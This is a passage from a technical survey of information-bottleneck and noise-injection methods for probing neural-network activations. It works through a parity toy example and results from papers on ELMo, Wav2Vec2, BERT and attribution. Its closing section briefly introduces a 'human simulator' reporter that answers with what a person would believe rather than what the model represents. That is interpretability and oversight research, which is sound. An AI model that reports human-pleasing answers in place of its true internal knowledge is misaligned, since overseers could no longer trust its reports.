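loss = E[−log₂ q(y | z)] + β E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))]

The first term is the usual penalty for bad predictions, and the second is the charge for the code.

### A Gaussian code in one dimension

In Alemi and colleagues' version, the encoder is a neural network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code. The reference is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The charge then has an exact formula:

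KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − ln σᵢ² − 1)

The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) because the formula uses natural logarithms. The penalty is zero only if every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, in which case the code is pure noise.

Training also needs a way to pass gradients through a random draw. The solution is to draw ε from the standard Gaussian and set

z = μ + σε

All the randomness now comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the encoder's weights, so gradient descent can adjust μ and σ as usual.

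Representation B from the parity example has 20 random bits and a unit that holds their parity. Suppose the encoder reads that unit and sends one number, with mean +μ for odd parity and −μ for even. The table compares three such codes. The second and third use the fewest bits of any Gaussian code with the same accuracy.

| μ | σ | Charge, bits | Decoder's loss, bits | Accuracy | Total at β = 0.2 | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 2 |
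|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 90.9% | 0.47 | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.84 | 0.001 | 99.97% | 0.37 | 0.92 | 3.67 |

When the penalty per bit is small (β = 0.2), the clear signal gives the lowest total loss. At β = 0.5 the noisier signal does, and at β = 2 the loss is lowest when the encoder sends nothing.

The middle row also shows that the upper bound is not tight. That code lowers the uncertainty about the parity from 1 bit to 0.32, so it carries 0.68 bits, but the bound is 0.74. The extra 0.06 bits arise because the codes cluster around two values, while the reference distribution has a single peak.

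Alemi and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a code of 256 numbers and got an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the code carried less than the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. The best results came when the information penalty was between 10 and 100 bits, several times what the answer requires. A researcher who tunes β for accuracy may therefore get a code that carries much more information than the answer.

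### Compressing ELMo for parsing

Li and Eisner (2019), in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, put a bottleneck on frozen ELMo activations and tried to recover each sentence's dependency tree. Their encoder had one hidden layer and compressed each word's activations separately. The decoder was a complete neural parser that read the codes for the whole sentence. They tried continuous codes, which were lists of numbers with Gaussian noise, and discrete codes, in which each word got one tag from a set of 32, 64 or 128.

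ELMo's activations at one word also contain information about its neighbours. Li and Eisner wanted each code to describe mainly its own word, so they added a second penalty on any information in the code beyond what ELMo's context-free vector for that word contains. The penalty made little difference, because even without it a code held at most about 50 nats (72 bits) of information about the sentence, and at most about 3.5 nats (5 bits) of that went beyond the word's own vector.

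A bottleneck may not stop a probe from memorising. Picking one word out of a million takes 20 bits, so a 72-bit code has ample room to identify the word and let the decoder look up facts about it. Stronger compression removes much of this identifying information. Li and Eisner trained a classifier to recover a word's stem, such as "play" from "player", from the continuous codes for English. With light compression, its error could be below 15%. At β = 0.01, the error was 66% for codes made from ELMo's first layer and 89% for codes made from the second.

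With 64 tags, the discrete codes retained 71% of the information about parts of speech, averaged over nine languages, even though training used no part-of-speech labels.

For the continuous codes, Li and Eisner measured the percentage of words that the parser attached to the right parent with the right grammatical label. The middle column uses the same encoder with its noise set to zero.

| Language | Uncompressed | Encoder without noise | Bottleneck |
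|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.1 | 75.9 | 77.9 |
| Chinese | 70.9 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| English | 82.4 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| French | 78.4 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| Hindi | 87.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Italian | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Portuguese | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Russian | 78.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Spanish | 80.8 | 83.5 | 83.7 |

The bottleneck beat uncompressed activations in 8 of the 9 languages. Li and Eisner report that it beat every alternative in those languages, but it only tied the noiseless encoder in Italian, and the difference in Spanish was not statistically significant. The noise therefore clearly helped in six languages, by 1.2 to 2.0 points. In French and Spanish, most of the improvement came from training an encoder rather than from adding noise.

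The bottleneck improved parsing, but this is weak evidence about whether ELMo had already computed the trees, because the decoder's parser is a large network that can combine information from every word in the sentence.

### Separating words from voice

Activations in a speech model mix what someone says with how they sound. In *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024) used two bottlenecks in sequence to separate them while keeping the speech model frozen.

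They first trained a textual code from which a linear decoder could transcribe speech. A penalty on the amount of information in the code pushes the encoder to drop everything that doesn't help with transcription. Next they froze this code and trained an acoustic code to predict the speaker's emotion or identity. The second decoder receives both codes, so repeating the words in the acoustic code would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

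Mohebbi and colleagues then trained new probes on each code. The table gives the results for the large version of Wav2Vec2, a speech model trained on unlabelled audio. The word error rate is the number of transcription errors per word, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy.

| Input to the probe | Word error rate | Loudness | Pitch | Gender | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.56 | 56% | 80% | 100% | 98% |
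| Textual code | 0.37 | 26% | 27% | 52% | 7% |
| Acoustic code, trained on emotion | 1 | 34% | 38% | 69% | 26% |
| Acoustic code, trained on speakers | 1 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4% |

The textual and acoustic codes were well separated. Probes could barely tell men from women using the textual code, and could not transcribe anything from the acoustic ones. When Mohebbi and colleagues removed the penalty on information, task performance improved marginally but the codes overlapped, so the bottleneck was responsible for the separation. However, the probes were simple, and a larger one might still find some information about the voice in the textual code.

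Transcription was also more accurate from the textual code than from the activations it came from, with a word error rate of 0.37 instead of 0.56. By the data processing inequality, the encoder can't have added information about the words in a recording, so it must have made that information easier for a linear probe to use. On a version of Wav2Vec2 that its developers had already fine-tuned for transcription, the encoder didn't improve accuracy, with rates of 0.15 from the code and 0.14 from the activations.

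Some of the improvement probably came from extra labels, because the encoder had already learned from 17.4 hours of transcribed speech. When both were trained on the same recordings, the gap was small on HuBERT, a similar model. The error rate fell from 0.45 to 0.41 on the smaller version and rose from 0.35 to 0.37 on the larger. In either case, an encoder that has learned from labels can add something of its own to the code.

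### Bottlenecks on probes in 2026

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts a bottleneck on a probe that detects when a model describing an image hallucinates, for example by mentioning an object that isn't in the picture. A multi-layer encoder compresses the outputs of all the model's attention heads into a code of 256 numbers, and a linear decoder turns the code into a risk score.

They scored the probe by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for a perfect detector. One test used M-HalDetect, a fixed set of longer image descriptions in which experts had marked the errors. Using the internal states of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on these descriptions, the probe scored 82.4 with the information penalty and 71.9 without it. Using those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 80.8 and 67.3. The probe was also more robust than competing detectors to a change of dataset and to blurred or rotated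 images. So the bottleneck makes this detector more accurate, probably because it reduces overfitting to a very large input.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a good detector, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the base model or the encoder does the detecting. Their results leave open whether the base model represents that a description is wrong. The encoder reads some heads that carry information about the image and others that carry information about the text, so it might compare the two itself.

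*Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) uses a bottleneck for measurement, training an encoder and a linear decoder on the last hidden layer of a frozen network. It estimates I(Z; X) with the average KL penalty, and the information about the task with the lower bound on I(Z; Y). Both estimates describe the code that this particular encoder produced, and another encoder could give different estimates for the same layer.

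Zhang and colleagues, like Mohebbi and colleagues, train with noise but make their final predictions from the mean μ. In the parity example, removing the noise from the middle code would raise its accuracy from 90.9% to 100%, and the penalty of 0.74 bits would no longer describe the code that the decoder receives.

### How the encoder can compute the answer

The most serious objection concerns where the bottleneck sits. The charge applies to what leaves the encoder, but the encoder itself reads the activations in full. Goyal, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck*, point out that it has to process the whole input before it can compress anything. (Their alternative, designed for reinforcement learning, decides in advance whether to read a costly part of the input. When it does read that part, it reads it without loss.)

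In the parity example, an encoder for representation A can compute the parity of the 20 bits and send only the result. If it sends the same noisy number as the encoder for B, the prediction loss and the information penalty are the same for both. A researcher who saw only these two terms could not tell whether the base model or the encoder had computed the parity.

The objective even rewards the encoder for doing this. At β = 0.2, passing all 20 bits to a decoder that computes the parity would add at least 4 to the loss. Guessing gives a total loss of 1, and computing the parity in the encoder and sending it clearly gives 0.37. The bottleneck therefore moves the computation from the decoder into the encoder, because the loss penalizes the information the encoder sends but not the computation it does.

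The bottleneck loss also doesn't penalise memorising in the encoder. Suppose every 20-bit string has a random label, as in a control task, and the encoder stores all 1,048,576 of them. It still sends at most 1 bit per string, so the penalty is no higher than for true parity labels, though a description-length measure would include the stored labels. The noise may make memorising harder in practice, as Alemi and colleagues' lower error rate suggests, but the loss doesn't measure how much the encoder has memorised. A researcher could penalise information in both the code and the encoder's weights by adding noise to each, but a fixed program for parity would still add no penalty.

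### Restricting the encoder

The penalty is more informative when the encoder is limited in what it can compute. If the encoder is linear, each number in the code is a weighted sum of the activations plus noise. If the decoder is also linear, the whole probe is a noisy linear probe, which can learn the parity from B but learns nothing about it from A.

With a linear encoder and a more powerful decoder, the probe can succeed on A but needs more bits than on B. On A, the encoder can send the number of ones, which carries about 3.2 bits, and the decoder works out whether that number is odd. On B, the encoder needs to send only the parity, which is 1 bit. The difference in bits now reflects what the base model has computed.

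Encoding each token separately, as Li and Eisner do, helps only if the computation combines information from different tokens. If A's 20 bits are spread over 20 tokens, one at each, an encoder that handles one token at a time can't compute their parity, so it has to send all 20 bits and leave the parity to the decoder. If the base model has already computed the parity and stored it at one token, the encoder needs to send only 1 bit. But if all 20 bits are at the same token, the encoder can compute their parity itself, so encoding tokens separately doesn't help.

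A third option is to train the encoder without labels and then keep it fixed. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied how far ahead language models plan and wanted to avoid results that came from a probe's own learning. They used an encoder that maps each block of activations to one of a finite set of codes, and trained it only on reconstructing the activations. They then measured the mutual information between the codes for different parts of the model's computation.

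An encoder like this never gets the labels, so it can't learn from them to compute parity. But it may discard the parity. A code that keeps fewer than 20 of A's bits carries no information about their parity. On B, a code with room for only a few units holds the parity only if the parity unit is one of them, and the reconstruction objective doesn't favor that unit over the other 20. A negative result could therefore come from the compression.

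*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these restrictions. For each token, an encoder computes 32,768 weighted sums of the activations, called concepts, and keeps the 16 largest. A language model, the decoder, reads these 16 concepts and answers questions about the base model. The encoder and decoder first learn to predict ordinary web text. The encoder then stays frozen while the decoder learns to answer questions. The encoder never receives the question.

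Despite these limits, the system did about as well as a similar decoder that read the full activations when both were tested on the base model's assumptions about a user's age and gender. This held once the first stage of training had reached 36 million tokens. The bottleneck reduced performance on some harder tasks. A frozen encoder trained only to reconstruct activations did poorly on the questions about users, so the training task matters.

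Keeping the largest sums is not a linear operation, though, and in principle it is enough to compute parity. Let c be the number of ones among the 20 bits, and give each concept j from 0 to 20 the score

jc − j²/2 = c²/2 − (j − c)²/2

Each score is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, and the concept with j = c has the largest score. An encoder that keeps only the top concept therefore passes on the number of ones, and the decoder can look up whether that number is odd. The same method works for an encoder that keeps 16 concepts if there are 16 copies of each. This is unlikely to happen in Huang and colleagues' system because training on web text prediction puts little pressure on the encoder to compute the answer to a question that comes later.

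The simplest fixed arrangement has no encoder at all and adds noise directly to the activations.

### When the activations determine the label

*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that when the label is a function of the input, varying β fails to trace the curve of how much information a code can hold about the label for each number of bits it carries. Parity is a function of the input, and part of speech roughly is.

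No code can carry more bits about the label than about the activations, or more than the label's entropy. For any β between 0 and 1, it follows that

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z; Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

A code that copies the label reaches this upper limit, so it is optimal for every such β. For parity, the best code sends 1 bit whether β is 0.1 or 0.9. If the label is only nearly a function of the input, the optimal codes are all close to this one.

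The full trade-off curve is a straight line that rises one bit for one bit up to H(Y) and then stays flat. To reach the points along the rising part, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the charge and maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)²

For parity, a code that sends r bits (at most 1) scores r − βr². If β is at least 0.5, the score is highest at r = 1/(2β), so the best code sends half a bit when β = 1 and a quarter of a bit when β = 2. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) generalises the squared penalty to any increasing, strictly convex function of I(Z; X), which penalises each further bit more than the last.

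Kolchinsky and colleagues tried both objectives on handwritten digits. As β varied, the original objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one cluster of codes for each digit, and a single cluster for everything. The squared version gave 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters as β rose from 0.05 to 2.

The intermediate codes were not very meaningful. One three-cluster solution put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the remaining eight digits in the third, and repeated runs grouped the digits differently. Every point on the rising line also has a trivial solution that sends the correct label some of the time and a constant otherwise.

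The remedy does not solve the problem that matters for probing. If the activations determine the label, the curve depends only on the label's entropy, so it is identical for A and B and for any other activations that preserve the input. Tracing the whole curve with an unrestricted encoder therefore gives no information about what the base model has computed.

The Gaussian codes in the earlier table changed with β because the information penalty for a nearly perfect copy of the parity was 1.84 bits, although the copy carries only 1 bit. The excess comes from the choice of reference distribution and is the same for A and B, so the change doesn't help distinguish them.

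### Testing whether the base model has discarded its input

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) apply the bottleneck idea to the base model instead of the probe. They use a functional information bottleneck to test whether the activations still contain the answer and whether they have lost the parts of the input irrelevant to it. The method doesn't add noise or train a code.

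They studied small networks that estimate a hidden quantity from noisy signals. In one task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same stimulus, with a strength that varies from trial to trial. The best possible estimate depends on the posterior, the probability of each stimulus value given the signals. Earlier researchers had frozen such a network and attached it to a larger one that received a third signal. The combination performed optimally, which those researchers took as evidence that the first network represents the posterior.

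Kalburge and Lengyel object that a "copycat" network, which only passes its inputs along, does equally well in this test, because a capable reader can always compute the posterior from a copy of the raw signals. They call the mistaken inference the readout fallacy. It is the same mistake as crediting A with parity because a powerful probe can find it there.

Their test therefore uses two large probes, one to recover the posterior from the activations and one to reconstruct the input. If a network has replaced its input with the posterior, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. The first probe worked reasonably well on the trained networks, but in most cases they had discarded no more of the input than the copycat. Networks that tracked a moving quantity lost some information about past signals, though much less than an ideal method would. The posterior was also harder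 to recover from them than from the copycat.

When a representation passes this test, the general argument for explaining away a probe's success no longer applies, because that argument depends on the activations preserving the input. If the input is gone and the answer remains, the probe has nothing to compute the answer from, so the base model must have computed it.

Failing the test shows much less. B fails because it keeps all 20 bits alongside their parity, even though the base model has done the whole computation. Kalburge and Lengyel use a weaker standard, which lets the activations keep the input as long as a linear readout gives the posterior. A linear probe had already shown that B meets this standard and A doesn't.

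Language models are likely to fail the strict version. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that a decoder-only transformer almost never erases its prompt completely, so a researcher can show at most that a particular probe fails to reconstruct the prompt. Kalburge and Lengyel used large probes to make such a failure more meaningful, and left the effect of probe size to future work.

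## Adding noise to activations and hidden units

A variational bottleneck adds noise only after the encoder, which may already have computed the answer. Adding noise to the activations themselves means the probe has only noisy inputs to compute from. By the data processing inequality, no probe, however powerful, can then recover information that the noise has destroyed.

Four techniques that add noise are easy to confuse:

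| Technique | Where the noise goes | What sets the amount | Still on when the probe is tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | Activations | The researcher | Yes |
| Attribution bottleneck | Activations, with a separate level for each unit | Training | Yes |
| Dropout | The probe's inputs and hidden units | The researcher | No |
| Smoothing | The probe's inputs | The researcher | No |

Noise from dropout and smoothing can change what the probe learns, but it doesn't limit the information available during testing, when the probe receives exact activations.

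### The Gaussian channel

Suppose an activation x varies between inputs with variance P, and a researcher adds Gaussian noise with variance N. Engineers call these variances the signal power and the noise power. The information that gets through is at most

I(x; x + noise) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits

This formula goes back to Shannon's *Communication in the Presence of Noise*. The information that gets through equals the uncertainty of the noised value minus the uncertainty of the noise alone. A Gaussian variable is the most uncertain of all variables with a given variance, so the noised value's uncertainty is at most that of a Gaussian with variance P + N. Subtracting the uncertainty of a Gaussian with variance N gives the formula. The limit is half a bit when signal and noise have equal power, and 2 bits when the signal has 15 times the power of the noise.

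The noise must be Gaussian and independent of the activation, and the signal power must be limited. Xie notes in *Lecture 18*, a set of information theory slides, that capacity is infinite without noise or without a power limit. A frozen base model meets the power condition automatically because it can't make its activations larger in response to the noise.

An encoder trained with the noise in place can learn to make its outputs larger, which lets more information through. *GRIP* (2026) describes a reasoning system that passes a piece of checked text to its decoder as four numbers, with added noise of variance 1. If each number has a signal power of 1, the Gaussian channel capacity formula gives a limit of 4 × ½ = 2 bits, at the low end of the paper's estimate of 2 to 4 bits. If the encoder could make its outputs ten times larger, the limit would rise to 13.3 bits, so the 2-bit limit depends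 on normalising the outputs.

If the noise is independent from one unit to the next, the information that several activations carry is at most the sum of their individual limits. Lecture notes from MIT show that the total reaches this sum only if the signals are Gaussian and independent of one another. Real activations are correlated, so the sum is too high. If two units always hold the same value before noise is added, and each has signal and noise power of 1, the sum is 1 bit. But all the signal lies in the direction in which both units rise together, where its power is 2 and the noise power is still 1, so the formula gives 0.79 bits.

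Researchers can make the same correction for any number of units by finding the principal directions of the activations and adding up the limits along them. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) does this for camera images from a robotics benchmark, each with 49,152 numbers, and the limit fell by a factor of about 30. Either way, the total grows with the number of directions, so a wide model can leak a lot of information even through heavy noise.

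### Parity under noise

In the parity example, if each unit holds +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0 and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.61, a probe that reads only the sign of a noised unit is wrong 5% of the time. The Gaussian formula gives a limit of 0.94 bits per unit. A unit with only two values carries 0.82 bits, and reading only its sign reduces this to 0.71 bits, the same as the noisy coin in the first section.

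On representation B, the probe can read the stored parity and be right 95% of the time. On A, it has to combine 20 noised bits, and it gets the parity right only if an even number of them have flipped. For a flip rate p, the probability of this is

(1 + (1 − 2p)²⁰) / 2

At p = 0.05, the accuracy is (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2, or 56.1%. Using the exact noised values instead of their signs shows the probe which bits are doubtful, but its best guess is still right 56.1% of the time on average.

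Noise thus creates a difference between A and B that no probe can remove, because the noised activations no longer preserve the input. The signs of the noised units carry about 0.01 bits of information about the parity in A and 0.71 bits in B. Without noise, they carry 1 bit in both.

The fixed program that computes the parity of all 20 bits also drops to 56.1% on A. Control tasks, description length and an ordinary bottleneck all failed to penalise this program. Noise also makes it harder for a probe to learn which bits to include, because Gaussian elimination needs about 20 correct equations. When each equation is right 56.1% of the time, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 1 in 100,000.

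Noise also interferes with memorising, though less than with computing parity. Suppose each string has a random label and a probe has stored them all. The noise leaves all 20 bits intact 35.8% of the time. Otherwise the probe looks up the wrong string, whose label is still right half the time, so its accuracy is 67.9%. The loss is smaller than for parity because a single flip always reverses the parity but changes a random label only half the time.

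Fixed noise therefore penalises computation only when the result is sensitive to noise in the inputs. If the label were whether most of 21 bits are ones, a probe could count the ones in the noisy bits itself and still be right more than 85% of the time, because a few flips seldom change the majority. A long computation on one or two clearly stored bits would also lose very little accuracy.

### Redundant and faint information

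The result for A also depends on each bit appearing only once. If the base model holds nine copies of every bit, with independent noise on each copy, a probe can take a majority vote among each bit's nine copies. Each vote is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000, so when the probe computes the parity from the 20 results, its accuracy returns to 99.9%.

| Standard deviation of noise | Flip rate | Parity computed from A | Computed from A with nine copies of each bit | Parity unit in B |
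|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.43 | 1% | 83.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.61 | 5% | 56.1% | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.78 | 10% | 50.6% | 98.2% | 90.0% |
| 1.19 | 20% | 50.0% | 72.5% | 80.0% |

At a flip rate of 5%, five copies are enough to make the computed parity more accurate (97.7%) than the stored one. Averaging the noised values works better than voting, because averaging nine copies divides the noise power by nine. A probe that receives several noised versions of the same activations can also average them, so researchers should draw the noise only once for each input.

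Neural networks probably contain plenty of redundancy. *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that adding noise to layers of the speech model Wav2Vec2 harmed transcription most in layers 6 to 8. The paper suggests that other layers hold local information, which the surrounding sound helps to restore. This explanation is an intuition, not a measurement, but it describes the kind of repair that the nine copies make possible.

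Noise can also hide an answer that the base model has computed. Suppose B stores the parity as +0.1 or −0.1, while the other units keep their values of +1 and −1. With a noise level of 0.61, the sign of the parity unit is right only 56.5% of the time, hardly better than computing the parity from A. But the base model's next layer receives exact activations, so it can multiply the unit by ten. A probe's failure under noise is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent.

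Shaping the noise would help with both problems. If its variance in each principal direction is a fixed fraction of the activations' own variance, nine identical copies receive identical noise, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. A faint unit also receives proportionally less noise. But some redundancy doesn't show up in correlations. A unit that holds the parity of the first two bits is uncorrelated with either, so it would receive independent noise, and a probe could use it to check its readings of those bits. Shaped noise also makes leftover traces that the base model never uses as readable as everything else.

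### Experiments with noised activations

Few researchers have trained probes on noised activations. In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) ran the closest published experiment, to test whether a vector's length holds information separately from its direction. They probed sentence vectors from BERT and from GloVe, an older model with one fixed vector per word, on ten tasks. They erased the direction by replacing each vector with a random one of the same length, and erased the length by keeping the direction and drawing a length at random. They then trained new probes on the altered vectors, 50 times for each condition.

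One task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, probes on BERT's vectors scored 0.938. Randomising the vectors' directions lowered the score to 0.556, and randomising their lengths as well lowered it to 0.497. The lengths of BERT's vectors therefore hold a little information about swapped words. The lengths of GloVe's vectors hold no detectable information about swapped words, but they hold some about sentence length, since probes for sentence length still scored 0.548 with random directions.

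This noise erases one property completely and leaves the other alone. It can locate information, but it can't show whether a probe's accuracy falls slowly as noise increases, as when the probe reads a stored answer, or quickly, as when it combines many precise values. To find out, a researcher would have to train a new probe at each of several noise levels. Such studies seem to be missing, so the difference between A and B remains a prediction about real models.

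Other experiments with similar names put the noise elsewhere. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (2026) uses wrong training labels as the noise. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) adds noise to the images before the base model processes them.

A researcher who tries graded noise should add it to a copy of the activations that only the probe receives, because noise inside the running base model changes the activations of later layers. It may also change the model's behaviour in other ways, since *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can detect such disturbances.

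Disturbing a model's activations while it runs can also test whether the model relies on them. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied vision-language models trained to produce a few internal vectors about the relevant part of an image before answering. They added noise to these vectors, set them to zero or swapped in vectors from another example. None of these changes shifted accuracy on a visual search test by more than about 4 points in any of five versions of the model. In the basic version, a linear probe predicted the answer with 32.5% accuracy from the vectors and 69.1% from the state that produces the answer, so the model evidently did most of its computation outside these vectors.

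### Noise levels learned for each unit

Instead of choosing one noise level, a researcher can let training find how much noise each unit tolerates. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used this to find which parts of an image matter to a classifier, a task known as attribution. They froze the classifier and replaced each activation R at one layer with a mixture:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

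The noise ε is Gaussian, with the same mean and variance that R has across images. The unit passes unchanged when λ is 1 and becomes pure noise when λ is 0. Training chooses a λ for every unit by minimising

loss = cross-entropy of the classifier's prediction + β × information charge

The penalty is the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and a Gaussian with the mean and variance of R. As in a variational bottleneck, it gives an upper bound on the information that passes through. For a unit with λ = 0.5, the average penalty is 0.64 bits. If R is Gaussian, the actual information is 0.5 bits by the Gaussian channel formula, because signal and noise have equal power. The penalty is 0.14 bits higher because Z, an equal mix of R and noise, has only half the variance of the Gaussian it is compared with.

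Schulz and colleagues got the best results by fitting λ separately to each image, in ten training steps with ten noisy copies per step. Adding up the information penalties at each location gives a map in bits. In a picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none. In another version, a second network learned to predict λ for any image.

They tested the maps on 11,849 images in which people had drawn a box around the main object. For a box of n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lay inside it. On ResNet-50 the share was 62.0%, against 46.8% for the best earlier method, and on the classifier VGG-16 it was 59.3% against 44.1%. In a second test, they covered parts of the image in order of score and tracked the classifier's confidence. The new method did better in three of four settings and slightly worse in the other.

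In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to BERT after its ninth layer. They deleted the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. A larger fall means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction.

| Task | Random tokens | LIME | Integrated gradients | Bottleneck |
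|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI, matched) | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

Jiang and colleagues write that the bottleneck outperformed both competing methods on all four datasets, but at this cut-off it did worse than both on news topics. The result also depends on where the bottleneck is placed. In their test on film reviews, the scores were most useful after layers 1, 8 and 9.

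Unlike a variational bottleneck on a probe, these bottlenecks have no encoder that could combine activations before the noise is added, and the base model's own frozen layers make the prediction. To get the parity right 95% of the time, the bottleneck would have to pass nearly 20 bits if those layers computed it from the 20 bits in A, but less than 1 bit if they read it from the parity unit in B.

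However, the noise levels depend on the answer. When Schulz and colleagues fit λ to an image, they specify which class to preserve, and the classifier usually gives that class a probability near 1 because the noise has removed evidence for other classes. A correct prediction through the bottleneck therefore doesn't show that the activations alone favoured that class.

A score of zero guarantees that the classifier does not need a region, but Schulz and colleagues note that the classifier may still use the region when there is no noise. For example, if an image contains two dogs, the bottleneck may keep one and blur the other.

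The bit counts are least reliable near the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that the Gaussian reference distribution fits early layers badly, which makes the counts there much too high. For a picture of a broom, the map became nearly uniform as they moved the bottleneck towards the input, and the broom was no longer visible in it. They instead put a bottleneck on the input itself, and used the result from a deep layer to construct a better reference distribution.

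### Dropout inside the probe

Dropout made Hewitt and Liang's wide tagging probes slightly less selective, even though zeroing random units should make memorising harder. Redundancy probably explains this too, but here the redundancy is inside the probe.

Suppose a probe uses a single hidden unit to store the fact that "flour" is a noun. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the fact is missing from about 40% of training steps. If the probe spreads the fact over 100 units, about 60 remain at each step, and the usual scaling makes up for the missing ones, so the strength of the stored fact varies by only about 8% from step to step. Training with dropout favors this spreading. A layer of 1,000 units has room for it but a layer of 10 doesn't, which may be why narrowing the probe worked so much better.

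Dropout on the inputs has a similar weakness. At a dropout rate of 0.4, all 20 bits in A survive only once in about 27,000 steps, and the parity is unpredictable if even one bit is missing, so a probe would almost never get a useful training example. But a word's identity is probably spread over many of ELMo's activations, and the probe can still identify the word when 40% of them are missing.

Experiments on image networks give mixed results on whether noise prevents memorisation. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compares several restraints on networks trained with real and with random labels. Dropout was the most effective at hindering memorisation without reducing accuracy on real data, and did better than Gaussian noise on the inputs or hidden units. However, the dropout rates went as high as 0.9, and the paper says that dropout limits the speed of memorisation.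 *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks still fitted random labels with a dropout rate of 0.5.

That paper's method learns the dropout rates during training, which is similar to using noisy weights in the variational code. The method resisted memorising random labels unless training started from a network that had already memorised them. In both papers, each image had its own random label. A control task is easier to memorise because the same words recur with the same labels.

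### Noise during training as smoothing

Gaussian noise that is present only during training has a different effect, which Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out for small amounts of noise. Let y(x) be the network's output and η² the variance of the noise on each input. For squared error, training with noise is equivalent to minimising

error without noise + (η²/2) × average of Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

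The added term penalises steep slopes, so the network learns a smoother function. Bishop derives it by approximating the output near each input using its slope and curvature. The noise has a mean of zero, so the terms proportional to it average out, leaving the squared slopes and a curvature term. The curvature term vanishes when the network's output matches the average label for each input, so the result requires plenty of data and a flexible network. The noise must also be small and uncorrelated between inputs. Bishop derives a similar penalty for cross-entropy, and *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) extends the analysis to noise in hidden layers.

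In the parity example, the penalty at first seems to discourage a probe from computing the parity itself. With values of +1 and −1, the parity is the product of the 20 bits (up to its sign). The slope of this product with respect to each bit is +1 or −1, so the squared slopes add up to 20. A probe that copies the parity unit in B has a single nonzero slope of 1, so its penalty is 20 times smaller.

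But a probe can compute the parity with zero penalty if its output is flat around each possible string and changes only in the gaps between them. With a noise level of 0.1, a unit at +1 would have to move by ten standard deviations to change sign, which practically never happens. A probe can likewise memorise words whose activations are far apart compared with the noise. Smoothing mostly prevents a probe from treating very similar activations differently.

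In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang trained one of five vision-language models with noise added to its internal vectors. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, and they describe its effect as approximating an information bottleneck. A linear probe then predicted the answer from the vectors with 41.9% accuracy, up from 32.5%. The model's own accuracy rose from 70.2% to 71.7% on the visual search test and changed by half a point or less on two others. The vectors became more informative about the answer, but these results don't show how much other information they still held, because a penalty on slopes doesn't set a limit in bits.

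## Restricting a reporter that could simulate a human

A human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe from the visible evidence, can do well on control tasks and description length, and noise won't stop it if the activations store the video redundantly. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalties aimed at this kind of reporter in particular. Training would minimise

loss on the training answers + λ × penalty

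where λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty has to break the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator, which answers from what the base model represents. It also has to outweigh any advantage that the simulator gains from copying labelling errors.

### The worst-case standard

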